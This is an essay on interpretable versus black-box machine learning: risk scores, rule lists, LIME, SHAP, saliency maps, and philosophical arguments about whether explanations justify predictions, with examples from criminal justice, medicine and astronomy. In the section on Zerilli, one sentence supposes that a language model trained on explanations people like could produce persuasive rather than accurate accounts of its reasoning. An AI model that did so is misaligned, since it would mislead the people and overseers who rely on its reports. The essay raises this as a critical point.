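*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts, hospitals and other institutions should use interpretable models rather than black boxes with a separate explanation attached. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read and follow directly.

One of her examples is a scoring system for the risk that someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. It has five conditions. Three concern prior arrests, including whether there were at least two and whether any were for breaking a local ordinance, and each adds a point. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or over subtracts one. The total corresponds to a risk:

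| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These figures follow the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. A 45-year-old who meets all three arrest conditions scores 3 − 1 = 2, for a risk of 73.1%. A 22-year-old with the same record scores 4, for a risk of 95.3%. Suppose the 45-year-old never broke the ordinance and a clerk entered the arrest by mistake. If the other two arrest conditions still hold, the correct score is 1 and the risk is 50%. The prisoner can find the mistake and show that it raised the predicted risk from 50% to 73.1%.

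A machine-learning algorithm called RiskSLIM chose these conditions and points. It considers whole numbers from −10 to 10 for every candidate condition and looks for the combination that minimises

average loss on the training data + λ × number of conditions used.

The loss increases with the model's confidence in a wrong answer, and λ is a penalty for each condition. Most conditions don't improve the predictions enough to justify the penalty, so they get zero points and drop out. Finding the best combination is computationally hard. Fitting an ordinary statistical model and rounding its coefficients is easier, but Rudin says this tends to give less accurate scores.

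A rule list is even simpler to use, because the reader stops at the first rule that applies. An algorithm called CORELS produced one from records in Broward County, Florida, which predicts arrest within two years as follows:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
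4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list has similar error rates to COMPAS on the Broward County data, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms also create more chances for mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, independently, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain an error. But COMPAS isn't a very good test of whether complexity helps. As Rudin says, experts designed it without standard machine learning, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Other studies she cites support her better, because they found that interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predict reoffending about equally well.

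When nobody can test a prediction, the main advantage of a readable model is that people can compare the model with what they know. If a city stops arresting people for breaking local ordinances, anyone who reads the five conditions will see that one of them has lost its meaning, while someone who sees only a final percentage won't. Reading the conditions won't show how much accuracy the model has lost, though.

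### Many models with the same accuracy

It may seem surprising that a sum with five terms could match a model with thousands of parameters. Rudin's explanation is that many datasets have a large Rashomon set, the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

Rashomon set = all models f with error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

where ε is a small margin. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the name in 2001, borrowing it from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

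Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise enlarges the set of models that perform about equally well. Two people of the same age with the same record may leave prison on the same day, and only one is arrested again. No model with just those facts can predict both outcomes. A very flexible model will fit such accidents as if they were patterns, so developers have to use simpler models, many of which perform about equally well. Simple functions can also approximate complicated ones, so if every curve close to a good complicated curve is also good, a smoother curve is probably among them.

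The argument does not guarantee that a particular dataset has a simple and accurate model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin and colleagues, reports proofs in specific cases that noisy processes tend to produce many good models, but it describes the further link, from many good models to simple and accurate ones, as a correlation. Rudin also cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores and replied to Breiman's paper. Hoadley found that every model using between 27 and 36 characteristics of a borrower did equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights.

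The Rashomon set also makes it harder to justify believing a single prediction. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, stresses that models with indistinguishable test scores can process the data in substantially different ways. If two models are each right about 700 of the same 1,000 people, they could disagree about as many as 600 of them. Both might be perfectly readable, and their test scores give no reason to prefer either. Rudin sees this as an advantage, since experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. That works well if the experts' ideas are sound, but Lombroso's followers could have chosen a readable model that fit their false belief that criminals can be recognized by their faces.

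### The price of readability

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, takes the more common view that more interpretable models are generally less accurate. Recent comparisons suggest that how much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on the data and on which interpretable model people try.

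*XNNTab* (2025) compares three black boxes with three interpretable models on seven tabular datasets. It uses macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against missed cases and weights every category equally. The better of the two traditional interpretable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, came within 0.05 of the best black box on five datasets and was 0.10 and 0.19 behind on the other two. The third interpretable model, XNNTab itself, is a neural network designed to have readable internal features. It was at most 0.02 behind the best black box on six datasets and 0.06 behind on the seventh.

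*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports an even smaller gap. KernelICL, its method, replaces the last step of a large pretrained network with a weighted average of the answers to earlier cases, and displays the weights. It was 82.88% accurate over 55 datasets, within 0.2% of the original network. A doctor could see which earlier patients counted most towards a prediction. But the rest of the network still determines which patients count as similar, in a way the doctor can't follow, so KernelICL is less readable than a five-line score.

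*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a number, plain linear models were among the worst and explainable boosting machines were among the best. Explainable boosting machines are a type of generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each variable. The predicted risk can therefore fall steeply with age and then level off, which a straight line can't do. For yes-or-no predictions, most of the methods performed similarly. A study that uses linear regression as its only readable model could therefore greatly exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model.

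Older evidence suggests that using interpretable models on tabular data causes a modest loss of accuracy, though whether that loss matters depends on the decision. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by a limited margin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

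Black-box models are improving. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, reported similar ratings for carefully tuned neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, much as she would expect. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a new pretrained network ranked first on the benchmark in September 2026. By November, another pretrained network, Kumo-Tabular, had a win rate of 94.6% among 99 methods on the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026).

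A model can often beat others by only a small margin. The leaderboard also lists the average percentage by which the best method for each dataset would reduce a given model's errors. For TabPFN-2.6, an older network, the figure was about 13%. If that network were wrong in 20% of cases, a 13% reduction would lower its error rate to 17.4%. A readable model that only matched TabPFN-2.6 would forgo about the same improvement. The extra errors might lose a loan company a lot of money, but a court might gladly accept them in return for a score that defendants can challenge.

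Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate work on images and text, and explains this by the lack of noise in such data. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a more flexible model can keep getting closer to perfect accuracy. Her best counterexample is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It was about as accurate as the black box from which researchers built it. A person can see which parts matched, but the network learned the measure of similarity between them. Rudin's advice to use readable models is therefore much easier to follow in parole decisions than in radiology, which relies on images.

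### Is understanding what people want?

In the 2020 paper *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that people seldom need interpretability for its own sake. In her view, they want a model to be accurate or fair, for example, and can often establish that without looking inside it. According to Grote and colleagues, Krishnan makes exceptions for public trust and scientific discovery. Grote and colleagues doubt the second exception, because a hypothesis has to hold up in further research wherever it came from.

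Krishnan's argument is convincing for a spam filter, whose mistakes anyone can count, but it is weaker when no test is possible, because reading the model may then be one of the few ways left to look for errors. Interpretability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using messy records dating back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But the power company's engineers could read the simple models and point out problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions significantly.

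### Are people any easier to understand?

Another objection is that human judgement is opaque too. Judges can't report what happened in their brains before they passed sentence, and they may invent their stated reasons afterwards. If people accept this from judges, it seems unfair to reject a network for being opaque. Grote and colleagues call this the double-standard problem. John Zerilli and colleagues raised it in 2019, and others have since defended a stricter standard for machines.

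Duede's account of expertise suggests an answer. People check a theorem by checking its proof, which is valid or invalid however the mathematician thought of it. An appeal court can likewise ask whether the law supports a judge's stated reasons, whatever really prompted the decision. A risk score alone gives the court no reasons to examine. The philosopher Uwe Peters adds that people who give reasons tend to keep their later behavior consistent with them. A judge who cites a defendant's youth as grounds for leniency will feel some pressure to be lenient with the next young defendant.

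This answer doesn't help the expert birdwatcher who can't say how they recognise a flycatcher, or the radiologist who senses that something is wrong with a scan but can't say what. People believe such experts because they are usually right, and it would be a double standard to dismiss a network with an equally good record on the same kind of case. Unfamiliar cases are different because people know roughly what leads other people to make mistakes, such as tiredness or bad light, whereas a network's mistakes can be hard to foresee. Scorzato notes that networks can misclassify an image with over 99% confidence even when people can't distinguish it from one that the network gets right. So even if the radiologist and the network have the same record, a hospital has a better basis for predicting how the radiologist will handle an unfamiliar case.

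## The view that an explanation produced afterwards can justify a prediction

A hospital that reads scans with a deep network usually can't replace it with a five-line scoring rule. Many developers therefore keep the network and, after training, add a second method that produces post-hoc explanations of its outputs. Unlike a test score, which averages over many predictions, a post-hoc explanation can concern a single one. It also requires only the model and an input, not correct answers, so people can produce one for a patient whose diagnosis nobody will ever confirm. Developers hope that someone who sees what a prediction depended on can judge whether it depended on the right things.

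### A local substitute and a way of sharing credit

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", stands in for the black box with a simple model that only has to match it near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. If a classifier labels an email as spam, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and records how the output changes. It then looks for a weighted sum of a few words, g, that makes this total as small as possible:

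Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z, g(z) is the substitute's, and π(z) is a weight that is smaller for copies less like the original. If deleting "free" usually lowers the spam probability a lot, the substitute gives "free" a large positive weight. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of the image instead of deleting words.

If LIME succeeds, it shows which words mattered for this email and in which direction, but not how the classifier treats very different emails. It also finds only the kinds of reason it can represent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No single patch is responsible for that label, so greying out patches won't reveal the reason.

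*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which explains a prediction using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The input's features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of a disease from two facts, A and B. With neither known, the predicted risk is 10%. It is 30% with A alone, 20% with B alone and 60% with both. How much of the 50-point rise comes from A depends on which fact the model gets first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

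| Order | Points from A | Points from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A gets 30 points and B gets 20, which add up to the 50-point rise. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way of assigning additive credits that meets three conditions. The credits and the starting value must sum to the prediction, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Twenty features have about a million combinations, so software usually estimates the credits from a sample.

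Withholding A while keeping B lowers the prediction from 60% to 20%, a fall of 40 points, but SHAP credits A with only 30. This is because the two facts together add 20 points more than the sum of what they add separately, and SHAP splits that surplus evenly between them. Withholding a fact is also open to interpretation, because most models can't run with a missing input. Software often fills the gap with other people's values, which can create impossible patients, such as a ten-year-old who has smoked for thirty years.

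### Heatmaps and small changes

A saliency map, or heatmap, is an overlay that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the network's final score. At each layer it divides responsibility for the score among the units that fed into the next layer, according to their activity and weights, until it reaches the pixels. Zednik describes maps for a network that reads handwritten digits, where the highlighted pixels look like the digit. He also retells a probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather in the photographs, which a good heatmap would have shown by highlighting the clouds.

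The map shows which pixels were important, but not which of their features mattered. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, notes that if the highlighted area contains a shovel, people tend to assume the network recognised a shovel, when it may have responded only to the colour or shape.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank turns down an applicant with an income of £28,000 and debts of £9,000, and the explanation is that an income of £31,000 would have been enough. Software finds such changes by searching for the nearest input with a different result, so a developer has to decide what "nearest" means. The model doesn't determine whether earning £3,000 more is a smaller change than owing £2,000 less. The applicant learns that a higher income would have changed the decision, but not whether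 the bank was right to base the decision on income.

### Internal computation and written reasoning

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a large network compute, as anyone can do by hand for a network with three units. Zednik describes a 2018 study in which David Bau and colleagues examined a network that generates pictures of churches. They found groups of units associated with trees. Switching these units off removed trees from the pictures, and switching them on added trees, with no loss of image quality. The intervention shows that the units help to produce the trees and aren't just active when trees appear.

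In another study Zednik discusses, researchers investigated how a network evaluates nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). It might work out the inner bracket first, or keep a running total from left to right, flipping signs as needed. After reading the 3, it would be storing −1 under the first strategy and 6 under the second. The researchers trained another network to read the stored value from the first one's internal activity, and the readings fitted the running total better. They didn't change the stored value to see whether the answer changed too, so this is weaker evidence than the tree example. If this kind of work succeeded completely, it would reveal the steps that led to a prediction, which none of the methods above attempts to do.

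Language models can also write out their reasoning. They produce text a small piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Steps written before the answer can therefore affect it, while an explanation written afterwards can't. Either way, the text may not match the computation that determined the answer. But a reader can check a written argument on its merits, which nobody can do with a heatmap. If a model writes out a valid proof, the theorem follows from the proof's premises, however the model found it.

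### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known example of an explanation changing what people should believe comes from a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues made bad on purpose. They picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on image features from a Google network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

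They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken courses in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, after which only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Seeing the photographs twice may have helped by itself, and nearly half the students had already suspected the snow, but the explanations probably made the problem much more obvious.

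The students learned from the explanation that the classifier relied on snow, and they already knew that standing in snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. Together, these premises give good reason to doubt the classifier's prediction about a husky in the Alps, even without a correct label for the photograph. A held-out test would have missed the problem if its photographs had the same backgrounds as the training set.

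Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem that nobody had planted. A classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94% accurate on its test set. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on web pages collected from elsewhere. A version trained after people had removed many of the misleading words was less accurate on the original test set (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%).

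### When the reasons look good

In both cases, the explanation removed a justification that people thought they had. One clear case of a bad reason can be enough to do this, and anyone who doubts the explanation can edit the snow out of a photograph and see whether the answer changes. Using an explanation to show that a prediction deserves belief is much harder.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran Google's network on a picture containing an acoustic guitar, and it gave "electric guitar" a probability of 32% and "acoustic guitar" 24%. LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues say that this increases trust in the classifier even though its top answer was wrong, because it wasn't behaving unreasonably. They don't mention that the fretboard is only a reason to answer "guitar" and doesn't justify choosing "electric" over "acoustic".

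An explanation, like a score computed from unlabelled scans, comes only from the model and its inputs, so a false prediction can be accompanied by reasons that look good. The explanation also has to be complete enough, because a list of ten good reasons may leave out an eleventh, bad one that decided the prediction.

A hospital could inspect explanations for a random sample of predictions. If ten out of ten looked sensible, up to 26% of all predictions could still rest on bad reasons, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 sensible explanations, that figure would fall to about 1%. This check is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the correct diagnoses, but it does require faithful explanations and doctors who can recognize bad reasons.

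Philosophers disagree about whether explanations provide justification. Inkeri Koskinen argues that they don't let researchers check, even in theory, whether a classifier's decisions are morally and socially acceptable. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that common post-hoc methods do provide ways to check a classifier's decisions. The husky case supports Peters, since the explanation revealed that the classifier relied on snow. But a check that finds no such problem is weaker evidence for trusting a classifier than this one was for distrusting it.

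An explanation produced afterwards supports a prediction most convincingly when it points to something people can check for themselves. A radiologist might overlook a faint lesion until a heatmap highlights it. Once they see the lesion, they have their own good reason to believe the diagnosis, even if the network responded to something else. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, likewise distinguish justifying a model's output from justifying a clinician's decision. They accept that explanations may not justify the output but think they can help justify the decision, especially alongside information about how the company designed the system and how reliable it is. Such explanations don't help much when the network detects a pattern that no radiologist can see.

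### Why an incomplete explanation may be enough

Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that approximated COMPAS with a linear model in which race was important. But race is correlated with other variables, so it might have mattered in the approximation without mattering in COMPAS. Developers also face "double trouble" because they have two models to troubleshoot.

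In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli thinks that critics like Rudin demand more than people normally need to assess a decision. When a council bans tall buildings, residents ask for the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, not for scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that people can predict a chess computer's moves fairly well by treating it as if it wanted to win and knew the rules. On Zerilli's view, an explanation is often good enough if it is short enough to grasp and lets people predict what the system would do with other inputs.

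For example, a parole network might approximately follow the rule "high risk if the prisoner is over 21 and the offence scores above 8 out of 10". Anyone could then predict a low risk score for an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7, and someone who knows about sentencing could say whether the rule is sensible. Zerilli stresses that the explanation only allows people with the right knowledge to assess the decision, and doesn't make the decision a good one.

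Zerilli applies the same standard to explanations that mention race. If a model uses only age and criminal history, an explanation that cites race is misleading, but he still considers it valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. That seems right for a researcher studying who gets high scores. But a prisoner who wants to challenge a score needs to know which entry on the form to dispute, and this explanation cites race, which isn't on the form.

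Zerilli also admits that people may know a system's reasons but not know how to interpret them. A model might learn that pneumonia patients with asthma recover better than others. The likely cause is that doctors treat them more aggressively. An explanation that cites asthma would be accurate about the model, but a hospital that therefore gave these patients less care would put them in danger. If nobody knew about the difference in treatment, people might not be able to tell even from a detailed explanation whether to believe the prediction. This limitation is serious for untestable predictions because many concern things people don't understand well.

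He also assumes that machine-learning systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. This is reasonable for a network that only outputs a risk score, but less so for a language model that writes its own explanations, because training that rewards explanations people like could favour persuasive ones over accurate ones.

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends inaccurate explanations by comparing them to idealised models in science. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, falsely treats molecules as though they never interacted, but it still helps people understand why heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside. Fleisher thinks that LIME misrepresents a network in a similarly useful way. Its weighted sum is simple enough to follow, leaves out features that made little difference, and isolates the ones that mattered to the prediction being explained. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also answers Rudin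 by pointing out that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth.

The comparison works only if people know roughly where the idealisation becomes inaccurate. Physicists know that the gas law is inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures. LIME can report how well its substitute fits the altered copies, but a doctor who sees only some highlighted patches doesn't know whether the fit was good. Fleisher's argument is also about understanding why a model gave its output, and that understanding isn't yet a reason to believe the output. The students understood the husky classifier better after seeing the explanations, and most of the ten who had trusted it no longer did.

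How much an explanation can leave out depends partly on who needs it. In Zednik's example of a bank that scores loan applications, a regulator needs to know which facts about applicants affect their scores, such as whether a foreign birthplace lowers them. An engineer who has to fix the model needs to know how it works inside. The regulator might learn enough from a method like LIME, but would learn nothing useful from a complete list of the weights. So Rudin is right that the explanation omits most of the computation, but some people don't need what it omits.

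*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends explanations as a source of scientific ideas. Oh accepts that they are only partly true, but thinks they can provide insight if researchers acknowledge their limits and test what they suggest. The main example is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. The explanations showed that the best network focused on nerve structures and two other types of cell, not on the beta cells that researchers traditionally associate with the disease. They also led the researchers to suspect that fat cells lie closer to the pancreas's hormone-producing clusters in people with diabetes. The researchers then measured the distances and confirmed this after controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

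By that point the measurements justified the belief, and the explanation had only suggested what to measure. Oh and Jin (2026) have since argued explicitly, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, that a reliable model with a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses but can't by itself establish how the world works. This defence therefore seems to offer little for predictions that nobody can test, though the reasons behind such a prediction may be testable. For example, nobody can rerun an election, but if a forecast depends on high turnout among young voters, pollsters can ask young people whether they intend to vote.

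### Does the explanation need justifying too?

Durán and Jongsma objected in 2021 that post-hoc explanations lead to an infinite regress. In the passage that Buijsman quotes, they imagine a method P that explains a black box A with an appealing picture, such as a heatmap. Someone who looks at the picture comes to believe that it shows how A works, but for all they know, P is as opaque as A. To justify their belief, they would need another method to explain P, and then another to explain that one.

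The objection is awkward for Durán to make. Computational reliabilism allows people to believe the output of a reliable algorithm without understanding it. If that is good enough for A, it should be good enough for P. Durán and Formanek's account also relies on a chain of methods whose end they can't identify.

Buijsman separates two worries. The first is that the explaining method is itself a black box, which usually isn't true, since anyone who knows some statistics can follow how LIME works. The more serious worry is that a readable explanation may be wrong about A. Checking this requires a test, not another explanation. Some tests are easy because people can run A as often as they like. To check the claim that an income of £31,000 would have been enough for the loan, the bank can enter that income and see what A outputs.

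Checking which features a model relied on is harder, because running it produces only outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, and limited each model to ten words per review. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the words the models used. The regress can stop here, because people can read these models directly, without another method to explain them.

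This answers the claim that nobody could ever have grounds for believing an explanation, but it doesn't show that LIME is equally accurate for a deep network. Researchers can't simply repeat the test on a deep network, because they don't know which features it uses. Galileo had a similar problem, since he could test his telescope on ships and towers but couldn't check what it showed in the sky the same way. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by planting a known flaw in a large network, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the snow, and checking whether the explanations reveal it. Such tests have had mixed results.

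## The view that predictions are justified by independent evidence

The researchers who studied pancreatic tissue didn't have to settle whether their explanation was faithful, because they could measure the fat cells. Some philosophers think this is how scientists should normally justify what they learn from a black box. If evidence that doesn't depend on the model supports a prediction, nobody has to understand the model. Such evidence is hard to find when no one can observe the right answer.

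### Using a network to decide what to look for

Since at least the 1930s, philosophers of science have distinguished how people arrive at an idea (the context of discovery) from what supports it (the context of justification). A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, and experiments can still support it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies this distinction to neural networks. Duede argues that a network's opacity does no harm if the network only helps scientists find a hypothesis, which they then justify by other means.

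One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number calculated by algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which suggested that a link existed. They then identified the three measurements that the network's accuracy depended on most. From these they guessed a formula, constructed unusual knots that didn't fit it, revised it and proved the revised version. The proof doesn't use the network, so the network's opacity doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

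Duede's other example is predicting where aftershocks will strike. The best existing theory scored an area under the curve of 0.583, not much better than guessing, and a neural network scored 0.85. When researchers compared the network's maps of likely aftershocks with maps of known physical quantities, they found that three quantities seismologists had not considered relevant explained nearly all the variation in its predictions. Duede says the improved theory is supported by physics and by its own success in predicting aftershocks.

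The knot example is the simpler of the two because a proof needs no support from data, while a theory of aftershocks has to be tested on data that the network was not trained on. If researchers pick three quantities because they match a network's output, and then test the new theory on the earthquakes used to train the network, a quirk in those records could make both the network and the theory look more accurate than they are.

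Duede's argument does not cover cases where people treat the output itself as a finding, as biologists do when they rely on a predicted protein structure. He thinks that, for now, only transparency could justify such an output. This seems too strong, since independent evidence can sometimes support an output directly.

### Asteroids in the Hubble archive

Asteroids occasionally cross the Hubble Space Telescope's view while it is photographing something else, and leave a curved streak in the image. Kruk, García Martín and colleagues (2022), in *Hubble Asteroid Hunter*, recruited 11,482 volunteers to look for these trails. Ten people inspected each image, and majority votes identified 1,488 trails. Kruk and colleagues used these to train a classifier with AutoML, a Google service that designs neural networks automatically. When they trained it on asteroid trails alone, it misclassified many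 cosmic rays and distorted galaxies as asteroids, so they added labelled examples of those.

The classifier marked 2,041 trails in the archive, including 997 that the volunteers hadn't reported. Three of the astronomers looked at all 2,487 that the volunteers and classifier had found between them. They accepted 1,790, identified 410 as cosmic rays, and rejected 287 because they saw no trail or couldn't agree that there was one. They then set aside observations in which Hubble had been aimed at the object on purpose, and pairs of trails that crossed or nearly touched, which left 1,701.

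So 28% of the candidates were wrong or doubtful, and the astronomers could discard them without knowing what had misled the classifier. They also compared the trails with the calculated positions of known asteroids, and 670 matched. This is better evidence than a second look at the picture, because the orbits come from other observations. The evidence for the remaining 1,031 trails is mainly the astronomers' judgement. But these asteroids are on average about four times fainter than the matched ones, which would explain why earlier surveys had missed them.

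The astronomers checked only the streaks that a person or the classifier had marked. The classifier found only 58.2% of the asteroid trails in held-back examples. The search therefore gives good grounds for believing that a particular streak is an asteroid, but much weaker grounds for believing that an unmarked image contains no asteroids.

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) use the search as an example of an opaque method that scientists can trust without examining how it works. The case is easy because the experts could in principle have done the whole job themselves, only more slowly. Doboszewski and Elder are more interested in a case where the experts can't look for themselves.

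### Why a telescope with gaps fits many images

In 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world, produced the first image of the shadow of a black hole, the one at the centre of the galaxy M87. The image shows a bright ring about 40 microarcseconds across, roughly as large as an orange on the Moon would look from Earth.

Each pair of telescopes measures how strongly the source's brightness varies in one direction and at one scale, like the strength of one pattern of stripes. An image is the sum of many such patterns. With only a few pairs of telescopes, astronomers measure a small fraction of them, even though the Earth's rotation lets each pair measure different patterns during the night.

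A row of four pixels shows the consequence. Call their brightnesses a, b, c and d, and suppose that the telescopes measure only two things: the total, a + b + c + d = 12, and one pattern of stripes, a − b + c − d = 0. All of these images fit perfectly:

| Image | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even glow | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bright edges, dark middle | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Bright middle, dark edges | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
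| Bright on one side | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A slice through a ring would look like the row with a dark middle, and a slice through a blob like the row with a bright one. Measuring the same two quantities more precisely wouldn't help to choose between the rows. Someone has to add an assumption. Assuming that the image is as smooth as possible, for example, selects the even glow. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019), in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV*, accepts that reconstruction always requires something beyond the measurements.

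The Collaboration therefore checked whether its assumptions had created the ring. Four teams made images without seeing one another's work, and a ring dominated the results. The Collaboration then simulated what the telescopes would have recorded from invented sources, and chose the settings that best recovered the known shapes. According to Doboszewski and Elder, these shapes included disks and pairs of blobs as well as rings. Because this test has ground truth, it can show that the method distinguishes a ring from a disk despite the gaps, but only for the kinds of source that somebody thought to invent.

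### Four conditions for an opaque method

The Collaboration didn't use machine learning for its official images. It has a growing reason to do so, because observations arrive faster than people can analyse them, and its image from 2018 data appeared only in 2024. Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting an algorithm that does this work, whether or not anyone can follow it:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
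2. Researchers track the biases that their own choices may have introduced, and keep doing so as they use the algorithm.
3. They test the algorithm in a domain that people have already explored by other means.
4. Its results agree with those of independent methods or other independent evidence.

A narrow training set can cause failures that are hard to foresee, as when a model trained on one set of simulated galaxies failed on another. But Doboszewski and Elder think an opaque algorithm can be trusted for routine work, such as watching M87 for changes at the resolution of the earlier images, if the training data are varied, people keep track of bias and the domain is familiar. For work that goes further, such as looking for finer detail, they think the algorithm also needs to agree with independent methods. If it meets these conditions, they see little reason to demand that it be interpretable.

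This view is close to computational reliabilism and has the same weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as a familiar domain. Doboszewski and Elder admit that this is subtle, since a new image may show a familiar black hole at an unfamiliar level of detail.

### PRIMO and its simulated black holes

Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2022) describe PRIMO, an algorithm they designed to fill gaps in Event Horizon Telescope data using knowledge of physics, in *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I*. They ran 30 simulations of hot gas around a black hole and took 1,024 snapshots of each, for a total of 30,720 images. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to break these down into component images. The first looks like the average snapshot, the second makes the ring thicker or thinner, and later ones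 add lopsidedness and fine detail. PRIMO searches for the weighted sum of 20 components, rotated and resized as necessary, that best fits the telescope data.

This fills the gaps because broad and fine structure are correlated in the simulations, so measuring one gives information about the other. That information is only as good as the simulations. In the four-pixel example, suppose every image in the library had a dark middle. Then b and c would be zero, and the only image to fit the measurements would be 6, 0, 0, 6. The answer would look certain, even though the dark middle came from the library. PRIMO's real library is far more flexible, but it is still the only basis for filling in what the telescopes did not record.

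*The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* (Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues, 2023) applies the algorithm to the 2017 observations. The resulting ring is 41.5 ± 0.6 microarcseconds across, in line with earlier estimates, but only 9.6 ± 0.5 microarcseconds thick, at most half the thickness reported in earlier work. The paper also notes that the data don't require the bright extension at the bottom of its image.

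PRIMO's training images are numerous and varied, but they all come from one theory of how gas behaves near a black hole. The simulated black holes all spin at 90% of the maximum rate, for example. This limit on spin did little harm, because PRIMO also recovered images of simulated black holes with other spins. In another test that Doboszewski and Elder mention, researchers built the components from random blobs instead of black holes and could still reconstruct black hole images, though they needed more components. This makes it unlikely that the ring is just a copy of the training images.

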